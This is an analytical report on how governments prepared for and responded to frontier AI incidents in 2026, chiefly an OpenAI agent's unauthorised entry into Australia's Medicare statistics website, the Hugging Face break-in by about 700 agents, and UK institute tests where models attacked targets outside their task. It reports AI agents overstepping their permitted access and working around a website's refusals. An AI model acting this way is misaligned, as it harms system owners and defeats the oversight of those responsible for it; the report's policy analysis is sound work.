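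The institute took longer to get access to the models. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, several companies made a non-binding agreement to let governments test models before release. Politico reported the following April that most of them had not yet given the institute pre-release access. By the end of 2024, the institute and its American counterpart had tested models from both Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The institute's first report on trends in advanced AI, published in December 2025, drew on evaluations of more than 30 systems, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026).

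The institute's tests in 2026 produced findings that an ordinary ministry could not have obtained. The institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, with some of the company's safeguards switched off. In simulations, the model attacked targets outside its assigned task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model, The Next Web reported in September.

Hogarth bypassed the usual rules on recruitment, pay and reporting lines, but he needed career officials to do it. The taskforce's first director, Ollie Ilott, had run the prime minister's domestic private office and, early in the pandemic, the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team. Other officials had to release the money, approve the salaries and grant security clearances. A weak administration would have struggled to do all this in seven months.

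Administrative ability does not explain the timing, however. Australia has a similar civil service and signed the same declaration at Bletchley Park, but its own institute opened only in early 2026, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The most likely reason Britain moved sooner is that Rishi Sunak, its prime minister in 2023, took a personal interest in the subject. Able states can build specialist capacity quickly once someone powerful asks for it, but Australia's delay suggests that they do not reliably start on their own.

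### Offices in Washington and Brussels

The Biden administration placed the US AI Safety Institute, the counterpart to Britain's, in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards and does not regulate companies. Congress gave the safety institute $10 million in early 2024, about a twelfth of what Britain had announced for its taskforce. That August, the safety institute signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their models. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and in February 2026 the centre launched a programme to develop voluntary standards for AI agents.

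The European Commission's AI Office has much stronger powers. Under the European Union's AI Act, it can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, order a company to withdraw a model from the market, and fine a company up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office reports a staff of more than 125, including engineers, lawyers and economists.

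Developers' duties under the EU AI Act began in August 2025, but the European AI Office could not enforce them until August 2026. The best-known incidents of 2026 happened in June and July, so they did not test the office's powers. Those powers also apply mainly to models on the European market, and the model that broke into the Australian government's website had not been released.

Frances Kelsey and her colleagues at the FDA understood drugs and could also hold up an application. The British institute has the expertise, and it could warn OpenAI before the company began releasing Astra on 3 September 2026, but it could not make the company wait. The public learned of the institute's results on 28 September. The European office can order a withdrawal, but it has had only a few months to show whether it will.

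Specialists can also lose control of the systems they test. Business Standard reported in August 2026 that agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had taken unsanctioned actions during the British institute's tests. The institute's engineers were well placed to notice and report this, but their expertise had not prevented it.

### The Medicare breach

Australia has an unusually well-documented case of an AI agent entering a government system without permission. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked its public models' usual safeguards, to research medical spending. On 18 June 2026 California time (early 19 June in eastern Australia), the agent opened non-public files on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's national health insurance. OpenAI learned of this in August while reviewing its agents' behaviour, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI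 contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI had begun the review because other agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. It found no evidence that the agent that opened the Medicare files had reached patient records.

Services Australia, the agency that runs the website, had not noticed the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that at a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" if the company had not sent an email about it. His answer is not a finding by investigators, but it is consistent with the government's emails and text messages, which show that the agency started to investigate only after OpenAI wrote to it.

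Outside researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, used public records to show that agents had similarly probed another Australian health body and two American websites in May and June. They linked the activity to agents that others had already attributed to OpenAI. A government team that knew what to look for might have found some of this at the time, but Transluce published its analysis in late September, when the existence of such agents was already publicly known.

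The documents, which the government released on 23 November, allow an unusually exact account of the delays.

| Event | Date in eastern Australia | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Agent opens non-public files | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 83 |
| Staff open the email | 11 September | 84 |
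| Staff confirm the weakness, inform the national cyber agency and take the site offline | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 19 September | 92 |
| The prime minister tells the public | 24 September | 97 |

A faster response from Services Australia would have saved little of this time. If it had acted the moment the email arrived, the website would have gone offline on day 83 instead of day 88. If OpenAI had reported the breach within two days and the agency had taken just as long to respond, that would have happened on about day 7. OpenAI has since shown that it can report this quickly. Kwon told the hearing that it had alerted the New South Wales government to another incident within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

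The government's delay of a few days would matter much more in a fast-moving attack. OpenAI emailed a public tip address, and nobody opened the email for almost 36 hours. Staff then waited until after the weekend to start checking the claim, although the agency has a 24-hour security centre. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, later said attackers now exploit a newly found weakness within about 10 hours, compared with two and a half years in the past. If he is right, the email went unread for more than three times as long as an attacker would need.

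Once staff had confirmed the problem, their ordinary procedures worked fairly well. They told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency, at 5.26 pm and took the website offline at 6 pm. They then searched their records to check whether the agent had done more than OpenAI had reported.

Australia's AI specialists were among the last to hear about the Medicare breach. On 19 September, someone in the responsible minister's office asked Services Australia's head of cybersecurity whether he had contacted the AI Safety Institute. He had not, because the initial effort had gone into handling the breach as a cyber incident. The staffer suggested briefing the institute on Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised". On 12 August, GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026) had covered the institute's first publication,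 which was about the risks when AI agents interact across organisations. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by that date. Australia therefore had people working on the relevant risks but no procedure for involving them.

Services Australia rated the incident as low in impact. That was reasonable for the data involved, but the rating system was made for ordinary break-ins and didn't cover the more worrying fact that a leading AI company took almost two months to discover what its own agent had done. British officials made a comparable mistake when they judged mad cow disease by what they knew of scrapie, which helped them respond but also led them to miss what was new about the disease.

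### Doubts about the breach

Some people doubt that the agent broke in. Martin (2026) reported in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* that archived copies of the website suggested visitors could reach the data without logging in. A former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said he could not understand why an AI agent reading a website was attracting so much attention. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had said that the site repeatedly refused the agent's requests and that the agent found a way around them.

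OpenAI's email supports the government's account more than the sceptics'. In it, OpenAI called the problem a security vulnerability and said the model had created a small test file on the server, which goes beyond reading a page. Neither side has published the agent's full records, so outsiders cannot settle the question. If the sceptics are right, the case is more about a badly configured website than about dangerous AI, though it would still show that the government did not know what its own site was exposing.

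Ministers' first account of the other affected websites was also too reassuring. In September the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said that the agents' contact with three other Australian sites appeared to be "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. By October OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites, and some of that data was not public.

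### Would basic security have been enough?

Before the breach, the Australian government had in effect argued for general competence in its advice to departments. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that the Department of Home Affairs expected AI to shorten attacks from days to hours. Home Affairs told departments to fix long-neglected security basics and said they did not need the most advanced AI models to stay protected.

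Other cyber agencies agreed. According to Cyber Daily's summary, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) recommended closing unnecessary routes into computer systems, installing updates faster, replacing old technology, limiting access and rehearsing the response to a breach. *How to Act Now to Prepare for Frontier AI*, the official guide from New Zealand's NCSC, recommends much the same. Nearly all of this advice would also be good against human criminals.

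The Medicare case partly supports the advice. The website was a legacy system, and replacing it or closing it off properly would probably have kept the agent out, whatever kind of intruder the agency had in mind. This is one of the clearest examples of how general competence could help against advanced AI, because the same measure blocks both a familiar threat and a new one.

Services Australia's weaknesses were also already known. In 2024 the national audit office found its arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective", according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024). The auditors thought neither Services Australia nor the other agency they examined was well placed to keep operating or recover after a major breach. An important agency was therefore weak even though an international index placed Australia in its top tier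 for cybersecurity. The advice was sound, but departments had been neglecting the same basics for years.

Better security would also not have required OpenAI to report what its agent had done, or helped officials judge whether the company had its other agents under control. It helps even less against a model on rented computers, because the government does not run those machines and so cannot secure them.

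### What Australia has promised

The breach made Australian ministers move faster. A Senate committee report published in November 2024 recommended a new AI law, among other measures (TechRepublic, *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk*). The government tabled its response about 16 months later, on 1 April 2026 (Australian Government, 2026). After OpenAI's email, the government set up a rapid review, received 18 recommendations and accepted them all in two months.

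On 10 November Albanese announced an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents quickly or refusing independent checks of their models. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the assessments, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government also plans to consider a new criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop a model from doing harm.

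None of this was law yet. The government plans to introduce its AI bill in Parliament in 2027, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The recommendation on reporting is that officials consider a duty to report, and it sets no rule or start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). Federal police told Parliament they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

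The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find capable people to test the models. A new regulator will have to compete for them with the AI companies, as Britain's institute did. The society benefits from demand for its members, but its question is fair because the announcement gave the institute more work without explaining who would do it.

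Marles said the review showed that Australia's cyber agencies are "among the best in the world". The government has published the recommendations but not the full report, and Albanese suggested that this was for national security reasons. As a result, nobody outside government can check whether the review examined why Services Australia missed the breach.

### Responses to the Hugging Face breach

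The July break-in at Hugging Face came to light much sooner. According to OpenAI's August incident report, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face, a technology company, disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. The attack was also far easier to notice than the one in Australia because about 700 agents took part, according to METR.

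Most official responses in the United States came in September. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI early in the month. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating several AI companies. Axios reported that this investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, so it could not have been a response to that disclosure.

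On 29 September, 11 weeks after the attack, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord, the Associated Press reported. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The signing only announced these promises, though they may still change what the companies do.

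Four days earlier, the United States had announced a channel with China for communicating about AI incidents, with another exchange due by November. It could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if one country's AI agents broke into the other's systems. The channel will work only if someone is ready to read and understand the messages, and Australia's inbox shows that this can't be taken for granted.

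California and New York had anticipated the need for incident reporting and passed laws requiring it before either breach. California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Its definition of a loss of control covers only cases that cause death or injury, so the Medicare breach would probably not have qualified as one. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a limit of 72 hours. If that limit had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by about 15 August, 26 days before it did.

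OpenAI made some of the quickest practical changes. Kwon said the company now monitored models in real time during training tests, with an alarm for unauthorised use of the internet. It was also spending more than $500,000 a day on a review of past incidents, using about 7,000 specialised processors, and had informed more than 100 organisations. This fits Hubinger's hope that a warning shot would change how companies behave, although OpenAI is the public's only source for much of this. No government could search OpenAI's records without the company's cooperation, which puts governments at a disadvantage.

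### States with different capacities

The World Internet Conference, an organisation based in China, has made one of the few broad comparisons of countries' readiness for advanced AI. Its researchers, led from Beijing and Cambridge, assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to 31 August 2026. They found that 16 countries had fairly stable arrangements for monitoring risks, but only about 40% had them for responding to incidents. Six had them for reporting incidents and near misses, and five had them for controlling how AI systems operate once in use.

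Richer countries were better prepared overall, but income did not fully explain the differences. Countries with similar overall readiness had different strengths, for example in safety research or coordination between agencies. The sample included only three countries from the two lower income groups, so it provides little evidence about weak states. The study warns against reading its results as a ranking.

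Their method has the same weakness as the pre-pandemic Global Health Security Index, which gave countries credit for published plans. On the day of the Medicare breach, Australia had a respected cyber agency, an AI Safety Institute and an inbox for reporting security flaws. None of them detected the agent, although an assessor could have counted all three in Australia's favour.

China has gone further than most countries in making AI part of ordinary emergency planning. Its national emergency plan lists AI security incidents, so officials have an existing chain of command to use. Rules that took effect in November 2025 also require operators of critical systems to report serious cyber incidents within an hour. These rules apply to cyber incidents of every kind, so they are general preparation that could help with AI.

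The AI-specific details are less developed. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) says the practical arrangements for prevention and warning are still being developed, and suggests that China borrow from AI companies' safety policies. China has issued rules on particular uses of AI, including generated content, humanlike chatbots and agents. In July 2026 the chair of an international AI meeting in Shanghai called for early warning, emergency response and international crisis management. None of this shows how fast a Chinese agency would notice an AI agent in its systems, or whether officials would tell the public if it did.

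### Why nobody can yet say who was better prepared

The harm in Australia was small for reasons that had little to do with the government. The agent was looking for statistics, found some and apparently took no patient records. The result in June could have been the same however well prepared the government was. Only an incident in which the quality of the response affected the harm could distinguish a prepared government from an unprepared one, and officials have not publicly described one.

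Incident counts are no better a guide. Suppose agents enter ten government websites in each of two countries. The first government finds and announces six of the intrusions, while the second finds none. The first will look less secure, although it is the only one aware of a problem. Australia is prominent in this record partly because OpenAI reported the breach, a senator asked for the documents and the government released them.

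A fairer comparison would need a problem that affected many governments at once. Something like this happened in October 2026, when researchers used AI to find serious weaknesses in a popular programming language and Australia had to take several government websites down for urgent repairs. Other governments that used the language faced the same weaknesses. Comparing how many hours each took to repair its websites would be a reasonable test of general competence under pressure from AI. It would not show how any of them would cope with an escaped model, which no software company can fix with a patch.
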